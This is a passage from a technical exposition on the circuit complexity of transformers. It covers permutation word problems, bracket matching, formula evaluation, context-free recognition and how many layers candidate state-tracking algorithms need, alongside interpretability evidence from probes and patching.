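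*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) credits this rule to *Regular languages in NC* (Barrington, Straubing and colleagues, 1992) and takes the definition of a solvable monoid from a 1988 paper by Barrington and Thérien. Suppose the five-cup game gains a button that returns the cups to their starting order. The button has no inverse, but the monoid of updates still contains S5, so lists that don't include the button are as hard as before.

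*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* is also useful for reading the rule in terms of ordinary programs. It builds on a theorem that Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965, by which every finite monoid decomposes into layers of a few basic types, with each layer free to depend on the results of the layers before it. The method for S3 has two such layers: a counter modulo 2 determines the signs for a counter modulo 3. For variables with a limited range of values, the types correspond to different kinds of assignment:

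| Kind of update | Example | Basic monoids in the layers | Class of the regular languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 | a register that keeps its first change | AC0 |
| Overwrite a value | x = 4, later x = 2 | a register that keeps the last value written | AC0 |
| Change a value by a fixed amount | x = x + 5 | registers and counters modulo a prime | TC0 |
| Swap variables | (x, y) = (y, x) | also non-commutative simple groups such as A5 | NC1 |

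A simple group, in the last row, is one that does not decompose any further.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that idealised transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can solve the word problem of every finite monoid whose groups are all solvable. The construction uses one layer for each register and eight for each counter modulo a prime, so S3 takes sixteen layers. If TC0 and NC1 differ, the regular languages these transformers recognise are exactly the solvable ones. For transformers with softmax attention and log precision, solvability remains necessary, but whether it is sufficient is unknown.

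### Three groups with sixty elements

Since S5 has 120 elements and S3 only six, size might look like the source of the difficulty. Merrill and colleagues excluded this explanation in the design of their experiments by comparing three groups of equal size:

- **Z60** is addition modulo 60, like moving the minute hand of a clock by a given number of minutes. It is commutative.
- **A4 × Z5** combines an even permutation of four objects with a number modulo 5. There are 12 such permutations and five numbers, which makes 60 pairs. The group is not commutative, but it is solvable.
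- **A5** contains the even permutations of five objects. It is the smallest non-solvable group.

In each case the network sees 60 different tokens and chooses among 60 possible answers. A random guess is right one time in sixty, and a complete table of products has 3,600 entries. The repeated commutator subgroups have very different sizes, however:

| Group | Sizes of successive commutator subgroups | Solvable? | Word problem |
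|---|---|---|---|
| Z60 | 60, 1 | yes | in TC0 |
| A4 × Z5 | 60, 4, 1 | yes | in TC0 |
| A5 | 60, 60, 60, … | no | NC1-complete |

Z60 and A4 × Z5 are both solvable, but the order of composition matters only in A4 × Z5. Order also matters in A5, which is not solvable. All three groups have 60 elements, so if a network needs more layers for A5 than for A4 × Z5, the number of tokens cannot be the reason.

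A4 × Z5 and A5 are not perfectly matched. In A4 × Z5, a network can add up the numbers modulo 5 and ignore the permutations, which narrows the answer from 60 possibilities to 12. A5 allows no such narrowing, because all its elements have the same parity and, as a simple group, it has no smaller nontrivial quotient to track. The two groups therefore differ in how far a partial solution can narrow the answer, as well as in the complexity of an exact solution, and this could affect training. S5 allows an intermediate amount of narrowing, since parity rules out half of its answers.

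A group can also be large and still have a word problem in TC0. A counter of the seconds in a day has 86,400 states, but its word problem is in TC0 because addition modulo 86,400 is commutative, and the same would be true of a counter with twice as many states.

### Coins, code and chess

A task is at least as hard as composing permutations if any list of permutations can be easily translated into an instance of the task whose answer gives their product. The translation must be easy because otherwise it might compute the product itself. Translating in the other direction, from finite automata and Boolean formulas to permutations, makes S5 a natural test case for state tracking in general, as Li and colleagues argue, but it doesn't show that any particular everyday task is hard.

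Stories about possession give the shortest translation. Alice, Bob, Carl, Dan and Emma each hold a coin, and all the coins are dimes except Carl's. The text reports a series of trades between two people. Any permutation of five objects can be written as at most four trades. Each permutation in A5 can be written as exactly four if we pad the shorter cases with trades that two people make and then undo. The reader needs to follow only the coin that Carl held at the start. In Barrington's construction, every object moves if the formula is true and none moves if it is false, so even the question "does Carl have his coin back?" is NC1-complete. If only four people trade, the question is in TC0.

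In code, the coins become five variables or the five cells of an array, and each trade becomes a statement such as `x[1], x[3] = x[3], x[1]`. Without simultaneous assignment, a program can swap x and y by copying x into a sixth variable, then y into x, then the sixth variable into y. The code is hard to track because the variables exchange contents. If a program of the same length only assigned constants, one could find a variable's value by finding the last assignment to it. Merrill and colleagues suggest the translations for Python and for stories by example, and give a full proof only for chess.

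Their chess task starts from a given board and a list of moves, and asks for the final board. The list gives each move as a source square and a target square, such as (a8, a7). A black rook stands on a8 and four black queens stand on b8 to e8. To exchange the rook with the queen on c8, Black makes six moves:

(a8, a7), (c8, c6), (a7, c7), (c6, a6), (c7, c8), (a6, a8).

Between these moves, White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. One swap takes twelve moves in total, and similar sequences carry out the other swaps. After the whole list, the rook is on a8 if and only if the product of the permutations returns the first object to the first place. The positions can arise in a normal game, and every move is legal, but the task has to ignore the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. A chessboard has finitely many possible states, so the task is also in NC1 and is therefore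 NC1-complete.

This proof depends on the notation. Standard chess notation names the piece that moves and the square it reaches, so in the construction above, the last black rook move would give the rook's square directly, without any need to track the queens. Merrill and colleagues therefore claim hardness only for notation that gives source and target squares, and they note that standard notation may make tracking easier. Anyone applying the bound to a model trained on chess games has to check how the training data record the moves.

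The cup game can also be drawn as a graph, with a column of five points for each moment and an edge from each point to the place in the next column where the next shuffle sends its cup. Tracking a cup then means following a path from the first column to the last. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* uses a reduction from the S5 word problem to questions about paths, and from there to a task that looks simpler. The network is given the edges of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point, and must name the last point of the chain that contains the starting point. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can do this in one step without error for chains of every length.

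All these translations concern the worst case. They produce long lists of exchanges among at least five objects. Few real stories or chess games contain such lists, so a network that fails on them may still be right about most of the text it processes.

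## Nested structure of unbounded depth: brackets, formulas and grammars

Brackets in computer code and clauses in a sentence can nest to any depth. A string of brackets is balanced if every closing bracket has the same type as the most recent bracket still open, and no bracket is left open at the end. For example, ( [ ] ) is balanced but ( [ ) ] is not. The balanced strings with k types of bracket form the language Dyck(k), and Dyck(k, D) contains those that never nest deeper than D.

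The textbook way to check whether a string's brackets match uses a stack. Each opening bracket goes on top of the stack, and each closing bracket removes the top one if their types agree. If nesting depth is limited, there are only finitely many possible stacks (2,047 for two bracket types and depth 10), so a finite automaton can check the string. No finite automaton can do this for unlimited depth, because the stack can grow with the input.

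The TC0 bound on log-precision transformers doesn't rule out recognising Dyck(k), because TC0 contains Dyck(k) for every k. It's a common error to conclude that a transformer of fixed size can't recognise it. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, write that fixed-size self-attention networks can recognise the language only if its depth is limited. They cite a 2020 paper by Michael Hahn on the limitations of self-attention, but Merrill and Sabharwal list Hahn's result among those for hard attention, which confine a network to AC0.

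### Matching brackets by counting

A threshold circuit can recognise Dyck(k) in four steps, each of constant depth:

1. For every position i, compute the height h(i), which is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets among the first i tokens.
2. Check that no height is negative and that the last one is zero.
3. Give every bracket a level. For an opening bracket this is the height just after it, and for a closing bracket the height just before it. Match each closing bracket to the latest earlier opening bracket on the same level.
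4. Check that the two brackets in each pair have the same type.

The third step finds the right partner because the height never drops below an opening bracket's level until its partner, so any bracket that opens in between has a higher level. The circuit can test all pairs of positions at the same time instead of working through them in order.

Here are the four steps for the two strings above:

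| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First string | ( | [ | ] | ) |
| Second string | ( | [ | ) | ] |
| Height | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Level | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Partner | – | – | position 2 | position 1 |

Both strings have the same heights, levels and partners. In the first, the bracket types match in both pairs, so the circuit accepts it. In the second, the round bracket at position 3 is paired with a square bracket, so the circuit rejects it.

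Transformers can perform the operations this procedure needs. Jerad, Svete and colleagues note in *Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) that transformers with averaging hard attention and log precision can count symbols, store positions and test whether the values at two positions are equal. They credit Hayakawa and Sato with showing that log-precision transformers of fixed depth recognise Dyck(k) for any k.

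AC0 circuits can't recognise even Dyck(1). Take n bits, replace each 1 with an opening bracket and each 0 with a closing one, then add n opening brackets before them and n closing brackets after. The resulting string is balanced if and only if half of the bits are 1. By padding the input with constant bits, an AC0 circuit for Dyck(1) could therefore check whether exactly k bits are 1, for any k. An OR of these checks over all odd k would compute parity, which AC0 circuits can't do.

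The older Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks languages by the grammars or automata they require, puts these problems in a different order. A finite automaton can compose shuffles of five cups but cannot match brackets of unlimited depth. Constant-depth threshold circuits can match those brackets, but they cannot compose the shuffles if TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta prefer circuit classes because a transformer computes in parallel at a fixed depth, while the Chomsky hierarchy suits models that step from one state to the next.

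### Evaluating formulas

A Boolean formula such as ((T ∨ F) ∧ (T ∨ T)) ∧ (F ∨ T) also has nested brackets, but here the task is to compute its value. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that this task, the Boolean formula value problem, is NC1-complete. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer of fixed depth can evaluate all such formulas in one forward pass.

Jerad and colleagues write formulas in postfix notation, where each operator follows its two operands, so the example becomes T F ∨ T T ∨ ∧ F T ∨ ∧. They prove that a fixed number of layers can give every operator pointers to its two operands. A constant-depth network can therefore work out the formula's whole tree, even if it cannot evaluate it.

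Deep nesting alone doesn't make evaluation hard either. The formula (((x1 ∨ x2) ∧ x3) ∨ x4) … can nest a thousand levels deep, but each level only combines the running value with one new bit. "∨ T" sets the value to true, "∧ F" sets it to false, and "∨ F" and "∧ T" leave it unchanged. So the answer depends on the last operation that set the value, which an AC0 circuit can find. The hard cases are bushy trees, where both operands of an operator are long formulas, as in the balanced formulas that Barrington's construction turns into lists of shuffles.

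In *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*, Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) studied the task of evaluating a tree of fixed shape in which each internal node takes the majority of its three children's values. They place the task in NC1 and stress that an unconditional proof that it lies outside TC0 would separate the two classes. They also observe that the majority of a, b and 0 is "a and b", while the majority of a, b and 1 is "a or b". A majority tree can therefore compute any balanced formula of ANDs and ORs, so the task is outside TC0 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

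They trained four-layer encoders on trees with 27, 81, 243 and 729 random leaves, using a separate model for each size. Accuracy fell from 79.7% on the smallest trees to 68.4% on the largest. At every size it was within 0.3 points of a baseline that received only the fraction of leaves equal to 1. Shuffling the leaves without changing the label hardly affected accuracy, so the networks had apparently learned to count the ones without using the tree structure.

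Markers at the ends of subtrees made no difference on their own. When Liu and colleagues also trained the network to predict the value of every subtree, accuracy rose to 99.96% for 27 leaves and 99.36% for 81, but only to 77.2% for 243, and it stayed at 68.7% for 729. Accuracy dropped once the tree had more levels than the network had layers, which would be consistent with the network evaluating one level per layer. However, a layer could in principle handle two levels at once, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether limited capacity or difficult optimisation caused the failure.

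### Recognising context-free languages

A context-free grammar is a set of rules that each replace one symbol with a string of symbols, regardless of what surrounds it. For example, two rules generate Dyck(1). One replaces S with "( S ) S", and the other replaces S with the empty string. Recognising a grammar's language means deciding whether the grammar can generate a given string.

How hard it is to recognize a context-free language depends on the grammar. Dyck(k) is in TC0, and so is the language of palindromes, since a circuit can compare the first token with the last, the second with the second-last, and so on. The language of true Boolean formulas is also context-free, but it is NC1-complete. The hardest context-free languages are complete for LOGCFL, the class of problems that an algorithm with O(log n) bits of memory can translate into context-free recognition. LOGCFL contains NC1,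 and nobody has proved that it is larger.

The problem is harder still if the grammar is part of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this version is P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial time. No log-precision transformer can solve it for all grammars and strings unless TC0 contains every such problem.

Jerad and colleagues asked how much a transformer would need in addition to its fixed layers. They allowed two extensions. A looped transformer repeats a block of its layers, and the number of repetitions may grow with the input length N. A padded transformer receives extra blank tokens as room for intermediate results.

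Their algorithm works with statements of the form "symbol A can generate tokens i+1 to j". Two statements about neighbouring stretches combine into one about the longer stretch if the grammar has a suitable rule. But a parse tree can be so lopsided that it is almost a chain, and combining neighbours from the bottom up could then take about N rounds. To avoid this, Jerad and colleagues use a theorem from 1869 that every tree has a node whose removal leaves pieces of at most half the size. Cutting the parse tree at that node leaves an outer piece with a hole in it, so the algorithm also needs statements such as "A can generate tokens i+1 to j if Y generates tokens k+1 to l".

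There are about N⁴ statements with a hole, and each has about N² places to make the next cut, so the first row of this table lists N⁶ padding tokens. Because the pieces keep halving, 16 rounds plus a constant are enough for N = 100.

| Grammar | Repetitions of the block | Padding tokens | Padding at N = 100, without constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any context-free grammar | O(log N) | O(N⁶) | 1,000,000,000,000 |
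| Unambiguous | O(log² N) | O(N³) | 1,000,000 |
| Unambiguous and linear | O(log N) | O(N²) | 10,000 |

In an unambiguous grammar, every string has at most one parse tree, so there is no need to store competing ways of cutting the tree. Each round then reduces to evaluating Boolean formulas, which takes O(log N) repetitions. In a linear grammar, no rule introduces more than one replaceable symbol, and a single round is enough. The table assumes that some attention heads can attend to later positions. If all heads attend only to earlier ones, as in models that generate text, each padding figure grows by a factor of N. Jerad and colleagues prove that these resources are sufficient, but not that they are necessary.

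They also trained networks on six tasks and report the best of five runs for each. The largest gain was on postfix formulas, where accuracy rose from 67% at fixed depth to 75% with O(log N) repetitions. This agrees with the theory, in which the task requires growing depth but no padding. However, the fixed-depth networks reached 80% on formulas in ordinary notation, and looping alone lowered this to 78%. The bound can't explain the difference between the notations, since a TC0 circuit can translate one into the other. It also can't explain why the same networks reached only 85% on Dyck(1), 83% on Dyck(2) and 68% on palindromes, which are all in TC0.

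### The stack hypothesis

Suppose someone claims that a trained network recognises brackets by updating a stack once per token, each time from the previous version. This procedure takes n successive steps for n tokens, so a fixed number of layers can't carry it out at all lengths, although a network with those layers can recognise the language.

The claim may be weaker than this. After token t, the top of the stack is the most recent opening bracket whose level equals h(t), and a network can find it for all positions at once by counting. So even if a probe can read the top of the stack from a network's vectors, that is not evidence that the network updates a stack step by step.

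Precision also limits what a vector can store. With four bracket types, a stack of m brackets takes 2m bits, so a vector of O(log n) bits cannot hold the whole stack if its depth grows in proportion to n. The vector can still hold a nesting level and the position of the top bracket, which are enough for the counting procedure.

Ji and colleagues report a stack in Pythia-1B, a language model with 16 layers. They tested the model on strings with four bracket types and a depth of at most 16, and found 26 components that work in five stages. Layer 0 encodes the tokens, components in layers 1 to 5 write the stack, attention heads in layers 7, 9 and 14 read the required bracket type, and later components turn it into a prediction. The stack occupies a 24-dimensional subspace that records which slots are full and the bracket type in each. Removing this subspace from the outputs of the stack-writing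 components cut accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random subspaces of the same size left it between 58.4% and 62.6%.

This is good causal evidence that the model uses the stack's contents. It can't be evidence that the model updates the stack one token at a time, because the main measurements use 128-token strings and the model writes the stack in five layers. A code with a slot for each level works only up to a fixed depth, so it remains unclear what the model would do with more deeply nested strings.

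Small models trained only on brackets show a simpler mechanism. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained networks with two layers and one attention head per layer on 20 to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18. The first-layer head spreads its attention widely. When a closing bracket is due, the second-layer head puts nearly all its attention on the bracket that needs closing. Blocking this connection lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking a random connection.

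Depth could also be read from the vectors. Removing the directions that encode it had almost no effect on accuracy, but Sharma and colleagues also intervened on the vectors from which the second layer computes its attention scores, and found that depth and distance help determine where the attention goes. These results are what one would expect if the first layer counts and the second finds the latest opening bracket at the right level, though the researchers didn't test that algorithm directly. A successful probe for depth is weak evidence for a mechanism, because in Ji and colleagues' model depth was already linearly readable before any training, with an R² of 0.864.

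### Why attention patterns can mislead

A network can also solve bounded-depth brackets without ever attending to the matching bracket. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, analysed two-layer transformers whose first layer outputs only the type and depth of each bracket. They proved that, under mild conditions, such a network can predict optimally at every length only if it satisfies a balance condition. Write e(open) and e(close) for the first-layer vectors of a matching pair, and q and q′ for those of any two closing brackets, whose positions do the attending. With the second layer's key and query matrices K and Q, the condition is

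(e(open) − e(close))ᵀ KᵀQ (q − q′) = 0.

The difference between the attention scores of an opening bracket and its partner must be the same for every closing bracket that attends to them.

The proof inserts more and more copies of a matched pair of brackets into a string. These pairs don't affect which bracket must close next, but their brackets contribute to the attention sum. With enough copies, they would outweigh everything else in the sum unless the contributions of the two brackets in each pair cancelled out.

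Uniform attention satisfies the condition because all its scores are equal. Each position adds up the contributions of all earlier brackets. Matched pairs cancel, so the sum depends only on the brackets that are still open. The feed-forward step can then pick out the deepest open bracket. The attention pattern alone shows no trace of the brackets.

Training produces such networks in practice. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models that reached at least 97% accuracy with attention that mostly did not single out the last open bracket. They also proved that deleting weights from a larger random transformer can approximate any transformer, so individual weight matrices may look random even in a network that works. Sharma and colleagues' networks did attend to the matching bracket, so determining which of the two solutions a given network has learned requires intervening on that network.

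The circuit bound can't determine which solution a network learns, because both lie within TC0. *Patterning* (2026) describes a simpler case with the same limitation, using strings of up to 40 round brackets. The training data contain only balanced strings and strings with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network can label all of them correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two totals. The two methods give different answers on strings such as ") (", which the experimenters hold back for testing.

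Larger language models may combine several methods. *Failure by Interference* (2025) traces their errors with balanced parentheses to faulty components whose output overwhelms that of sound ones, but it does not attempt to reconstruct the full algorithm. In small models, by contrast, *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) extracts readable programs that count brackets.

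### The dynamic-programming claim

In the best-known claim about grammars, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) suggest in *Physics of Language Models* that GPT-style models learn context-free grammars by a "dynamic programming-like" algorithm. Dynamic programming solves a problem by storing the answers to smaller problems and combining them. In parsing, it fills in a table of which symbols can generate which stretches of the string, starting with the shortest.

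They trained networks with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, on artificial grammars with seven levels. Each rule replaces a symbol with two or three symbols from the next level, so strings can have up to 3⁶ = 729 tokens. The hardest grammars are locally ambiguous, meaning that many short stretches fit several rules and only the wider context determines which one applies. The models still completed strings correctly most of the time.

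Two observations support the claim about the mechanism. Linear probes on the vectors could identify almost perfectly which higher-level symbols each token belonged to, although the training data never showed these symbols. Tokens also attended to the ends of nearby constituents, sometimes hundreds of tokens back, which resembles how dynamic programming combines the results for adjacent stretches of a sequence.

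The TC0 bound neither supports nor contradicts this, because each of these grammars generates only finitely many strings and every finite language is in AC0. The number of layers, 12, is more informative. Filling in the table in order of length would take up to 729 successive stages, or about 60 per layer, so the models almost certainly don't do that. Working upwards through the levels of the grammar takes only six rounds, which would fit. "Dynamic programming" could describe either procedure, so a testable version of the claim would have to specify which symbols become readable at which layer.

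Jerad and colleagues regard their construction as a unifying account of such probing results, but it gives statements about stretches of the input their own padding tokens and uses more layers as the input grows. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had no padding tokens and a fixed number of layers, so the construction doesn't explain how they store a table, if they keep one. They would have to pack the entries for many stretches into the vector at one position, or store only a small part of the table.

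One of Allen-Zhu and Li's own comparisons weakens the argument from attention. They trained a variant whose attention is fixed in advance and averages over windows of past tokens, and it did better than the original GPT-2 design on the harder grammars. A network can therefore learn to generate these strings without choosing where to attend, so attention that looks like table lookup may not be essential to generating them. Sharma and colleagues' results on depth illustrate the same doubt about evidence from probes.

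A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2025), adds a grammar with one more level. This doubles the length of the strings, so filling in the standard parsing table takes eight times as many steps, since the number of steps grows with the cube of the length. A network that parsed level by level would need one more round.

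## How many layers each candidate algorithm needs

A 12-layer network can't compute the AND of 100 bits by taking in one more bit at each layer, because it would run out of layers after the thirteenth bit. AND is an easy function, since a single gate can compute it for any number of bits. Counting layers rules out a particular algorithm at a particular length, whether the function is easy or hard, and requires no unproved assumption. The TC0 bound rules out every algorithm for a function, but only as an exact method for all lengths. For the five-cup task, it also depends on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ.

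To count layers, we need the update rules of the four candidate algorithms that Li and colleagues describe. Let a(t) be shuffle t, s(t) be the product of the first t shuffles, and h(t, l) be what the vector at position t holds after layer l. Before the first layer, h(t, 0) = a(t).

Their main test is prefix patching, a form of activation patching. The clean and altered lists differ only in the first shuffle, and the experimenter copies the vectors at positions 1 to t after layer l from the clean run into the altered one. Let D be the log-probability of the clean list's answer minus that of the altered list's answer. The score is

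(D with patching − D on the altered list) / (D on the clean list − D on the altered list).

The patching score is 0 if the patch has no effect and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer. At each layer, the shortest prefix that restores the answer when patched shows how far the effect of the first shuffle has spread towards the end of the list.

### One shuffle per layer

In the sequential algorithm, each position keeps its own shuffle until the arrangement before it is ready, and then composes the two:

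h(t, t−1) = h(t−1, t−2) · h(t, t−2) = s(t−1) · a(t) = s(t).

A list of n shuffles takes n − 1 layers, so 100 shuffles take 99 layers, and a 12-layer network can process at most 13 shuffles. These counts are the same for five cups, three cups and even the light switch.

After layer l, the next step reads the state at position l + 1, so patching a prefix restores the answer only if the prefix reaches that position. On a chart of layers against positions, the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line. A linear probe for the state should be correct at l + 1 of the n positions, so its accuracy rises linearly with depth. The accuracy of a parity probe rises the same way if the vectors encode parity linearly, and otherwise stays flat.

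*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes the same one-step-per-layer solution for any finite automaton. It defines a shortcut as a family of networks that computes the same states with a depth that grows sublinearly with input length.

### Blocks that double in length

The associative algorithm composes neighbouring blocks:

h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1).

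After l layers, the vector at position t holds the product of the last 2^l shuffles up to t. A list of n shuffles therefore takes log₂ n layers, rounded up. Li and colleagues' version of the rule is exact only for lengths that are powers of two. For other lengths we can add blank positions before the first shuffle, as Liu and colleagues do. A list of 100 shuffles then takes seven rounds:

| Layer | Position 100 reads from position | Its vector then holds the product of shuffles |
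|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 99 to 100 |
| 2 | 98 | 97 to 100 |
| 3 | 96 | 93 to 100 |
| 4 | 92 | 85 to 100 |
| 5 | 84 | 69 to 100 |
| 6 | 68 | 37 to 100 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 to 100 |

Until the last round, the vector holds a map from each possible arrangement of the cups before the block to the arrangement after it, rather than the arrangement at any one moment. If all 120 permutations are equally likely at every step, the product of shuffles 37 to 100 gives no information about the final arrangement, because all arrangements are still equally likely after shuffle 36. A state probe at position 100 should therefore do no better than chance after layer 6 and succeed after layer 7.

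The number of positions where the probe is right should grow through the layers from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and then all 100. If the vectors encode parity linearly, a parity probe's accuracy should rise in the same way. In prefix patching on a list of 64 shuffles, the shortest prefix that restores the answer should end at position 1 before the first layer, then at positions 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 after successive layers. For 100 shuffles, the exact rule predicts the less regular sequence 1, 2, 4, 4, 4, 4, 36, 100.

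Liu and colleagues proved that transformers can run this algorithm for every finite automaton, including one that tracks five cups. For five cups, a vector of 12 numbers is enough, with five for each of two permutations and two for the position. If each permutation is written as a string of digits, composing 42315 with 12534 means replacing each digit of the first string with the digit at that place in the second. The 4 becomes 3 because the fourth digit of 12534 is 3, and the whole string becomes 32514.

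The construction places the positions around a circle so that attention can select the right partner for each one. At each position, one head reads that position's own vector. The other applies a rotation that corresponds to 2^(l−1) positions, so it reads the vector that many places back. The construction omits residual connections, which add a layer's output to the existing vector, and its feed-forward steps have three layers of weights instead of two. Its weights also depend on the length of the list.

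### A fixed number of layers

Li and colleagues' parallel algorithm needs the same number of layers for inputs of every length. For three cups, this algorithm is the method of signed rotations described earlier.

In Liu and colleagues' construction, a counter modulo any fixed number needs only one layer. An attention head gives equal weight to all shuffles so far, and an extra blank position absorbs the remaining weight, so the output is always the sum divided by 2T, where T is the maximum length. The feed-forward step then looks up the sum's remainder. It has to cover every possible sum, so its width grows with T. For a counter modulo 3 and 100 shuffles, it has 4 · 3 · 100 = 1,200 hidden units.

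Tracking three cups takes four layers: one for the parity of the swaps, one for the signs of the rotations, one for the sum of the signed rotations modulo 3, and one to combine that sum with the parity.

The construction in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* uses sixteen layers for the same group, which is too many for a 12-layer network. Both figures are numbers of layers that suffice, and fewer might be enough, so the sixteen-layer construction isn't evidence against a claim that a 12-layer network tracks three cups in this way.

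Liu and colleagues' rules for combining groups extend the count. Groups that run independently side by side take as many layers as the deepest of them. When one group determines how to read the elements of another, as parity does for the rotations, their layers add up and two more are needed. Applied to the groups discussed earlier, these rules give:

| Group | Layers, at any length |
|---|---|
| Z60 | 1 |
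| S3 | 4 |
| A4 × Z5 | 4 |
| S4 | 7 |
| A5 and S5 | no fixed number, unless TC0 = NC1 |

The associative algorithm composes up to 128 permutations of four cups in seven layers, so the constant-depth method for S4 needs fewer layers only on longer lists.

The general theorem shows that O(q² log q) layers are enough for any solvable automaton with q states, at every input length. For non-solvable automata, no fixed number of layers is enough with polynomial width and log precision unless TC0 = NC1.

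Finding a tree-like algorithm in a trained network doesn't show that the network's task lies outside TC0, because modular counting is in TC0 and can also be solved this way. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) builds a modular counter that adds the remainders of neighbouring blocks, using ⌈log₂(T + 1)⌉ layers for an input of length T, or seven for T = 100. The width of its feed-forward step doesn't grow with T. For a counter modulo 60 = 4 · 3 · 5, the width is proportional to 4 + 3 + 5 = 12, because the remainders modulo 4, 3 and 5 together determine the remainder modulo 60.

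The parallel algorithm should make both the state and its parity readable at every position within the same few layers, whatever the input length. Li and colleagues expect prefix patching to produce an L-shaped chart. Up to the layer where the computation finishes, restoring even a short prefix should restore the answer. In deeper layers, patching earlier positions should have no effect, because the last position already holds the result.

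### A walk between two walls

Some automata need fewer layers than the general theorem suggests. One example is an automaton that tracks a person in a corridor with positions numbered 0 to 3, who starts at 0 and is told to step left or right. An instruction to walk into a wall has no effect, so adding up the steps can give the wrong position. Knowing which instructions had no effect seems to require following the walk.

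Liu and colleagues found a method that needs only two attention layers, regardless of the length of the walk or the corridor. Here is an example with nine steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | right | right | right | right | left | left | left | left | right |
| Sum, ignoring walls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

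The corridor has four places, so we look back from the end until the sums have taken four different values. We reach the fourth value at step 5, and from there on the sums are 3, 2, 1, 0 and 1. We then find the last step with the highest of these sums (step 5) and the last with the lowest (step 8). At the later of these two steps, the person is always at a wall. Here the later step has the lowest sum, so the person was at place 0 after step 8. The sum has since risen by one, so the person is now at place 1.

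The first attention layer computes the sums. In the second, each head attends to the most recent position where the sum differed from the current one by a particular amount, so a corridor of four places requires seven heads. The feed-forward step that follows needs either an operation that selects the largest of several numbers, or extra depth or width that grows with the corridor's length.

Ruling out the step-by-step sequential algorithm doesn't show that a model uses the tree-based associative one, because the model could be using this method instead.

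### Parity first

The parity-associative algorithm splits the state into its parity and a complement, which holds the other information needed to identify the permutation. The network computes the parity of s(t) at every position within a few early layers. It composes the complements in a tree, using blocks that double in length at each layer, as in the associative algorithm. With Liu and colleagues' one-layer counter for parity, the network needs at most 8 layers for 100 shuffles, one for parity and seven for the complements.

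Li and colleagues deliberately don't specify how the network composes two complements, which is the hard part for five cups. If all the shuffles are even, the parity never changes, and the complement has to distinguish the 60 elements of A5, whose word problem is NC1-complete. Computing parity first therefore doesn't remove the need for more layers on longer lists.

It does change the signature. A parity probe should be right at all positions after a few layers, while the accuracy of a state probe still rises exponentially with depth. The patching result depends on whether the clean and altered lists have the same final parity:

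- If the parities match, only the complement differs, and the chart looks like that of the associative algorithm.
- If they differ, the last position has already computed the altered list's parity by an early layer. Restoring a prefix after that layer can correct the complement but not the parity.

Averaged over many pairs of lists, the chart should therefore have a region of full restoration in the early layers and a region of about 50% restoration below it. The border between the two regions should move exponentially with depth.

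Li and colleagues found the associative and parity-associative signatures in trained models, but not the other two. They stress that a signature is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the corresponding algorithm.

### Twelve layers and a hundred shuffles

The counts give different verdicts on the four algorithms for a 12-layer network and a list of 100 shuffles:

| Algorithm | Layers for n shuffles | For n = 100 | Possible in 12 layers? |
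|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | n − 1 | 99 | no, for either S3 or S5 |
| Parallel | constant | 4 for S3 | yes for S3; for S5 not as a method for all lengths, if TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Associative | log₂ n, rounded up | 7 | yes, for both |
| Parity-associative | log₂ n, rounded up, plus at most 1 | 8 | yes, for both |

The conclusion about the sequential algorithm assumes that each layer performs one composition. To finish in 12 layers, the network would have to compose as many as nine new shuffles with the running arrangement in a single layer. Liu and colleagues point out that a network can always compose shuffles in chunks like this. In general, though, the width it needs grows exponentially with chunk length.

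For five cups, we can estimate how many hidden units a feed-forward step needs to compose k permutations that attention has already collected. The step can use one unit for every route a cup could take from its starting place through k further places, which makes 5^(k+1) units. Nine shuffles and the running arrangement are ten permutations, so this method needs 5^11 units, or about 49 million. The feed-forward steps in Liu and colleagues' experiments had 512 units.

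Trees can use the same trick to save layers:

| Blocks joined per layer | Layers for 100 shuffles | Hidden units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 125 |
| 3 | 5 | 625 |
| 4 | 4 | 3,125 |
| 5 | 3 | 15,625 |
| 10 | 2 | 48,828,125 |
| 100 | 1 | about 4 × 10^70 |

Three layers of moderate width could thus track five cups through 100 shuffles. This is consistent with the TC0 bound because, with a fixed number of layers, the blocks must grow with the list, and the number of units soon exceeds every polynomial. But the bound sets no minimum number of layers for any one length. Seven layers is the minimum only for a tree that joins blocks in pairs.

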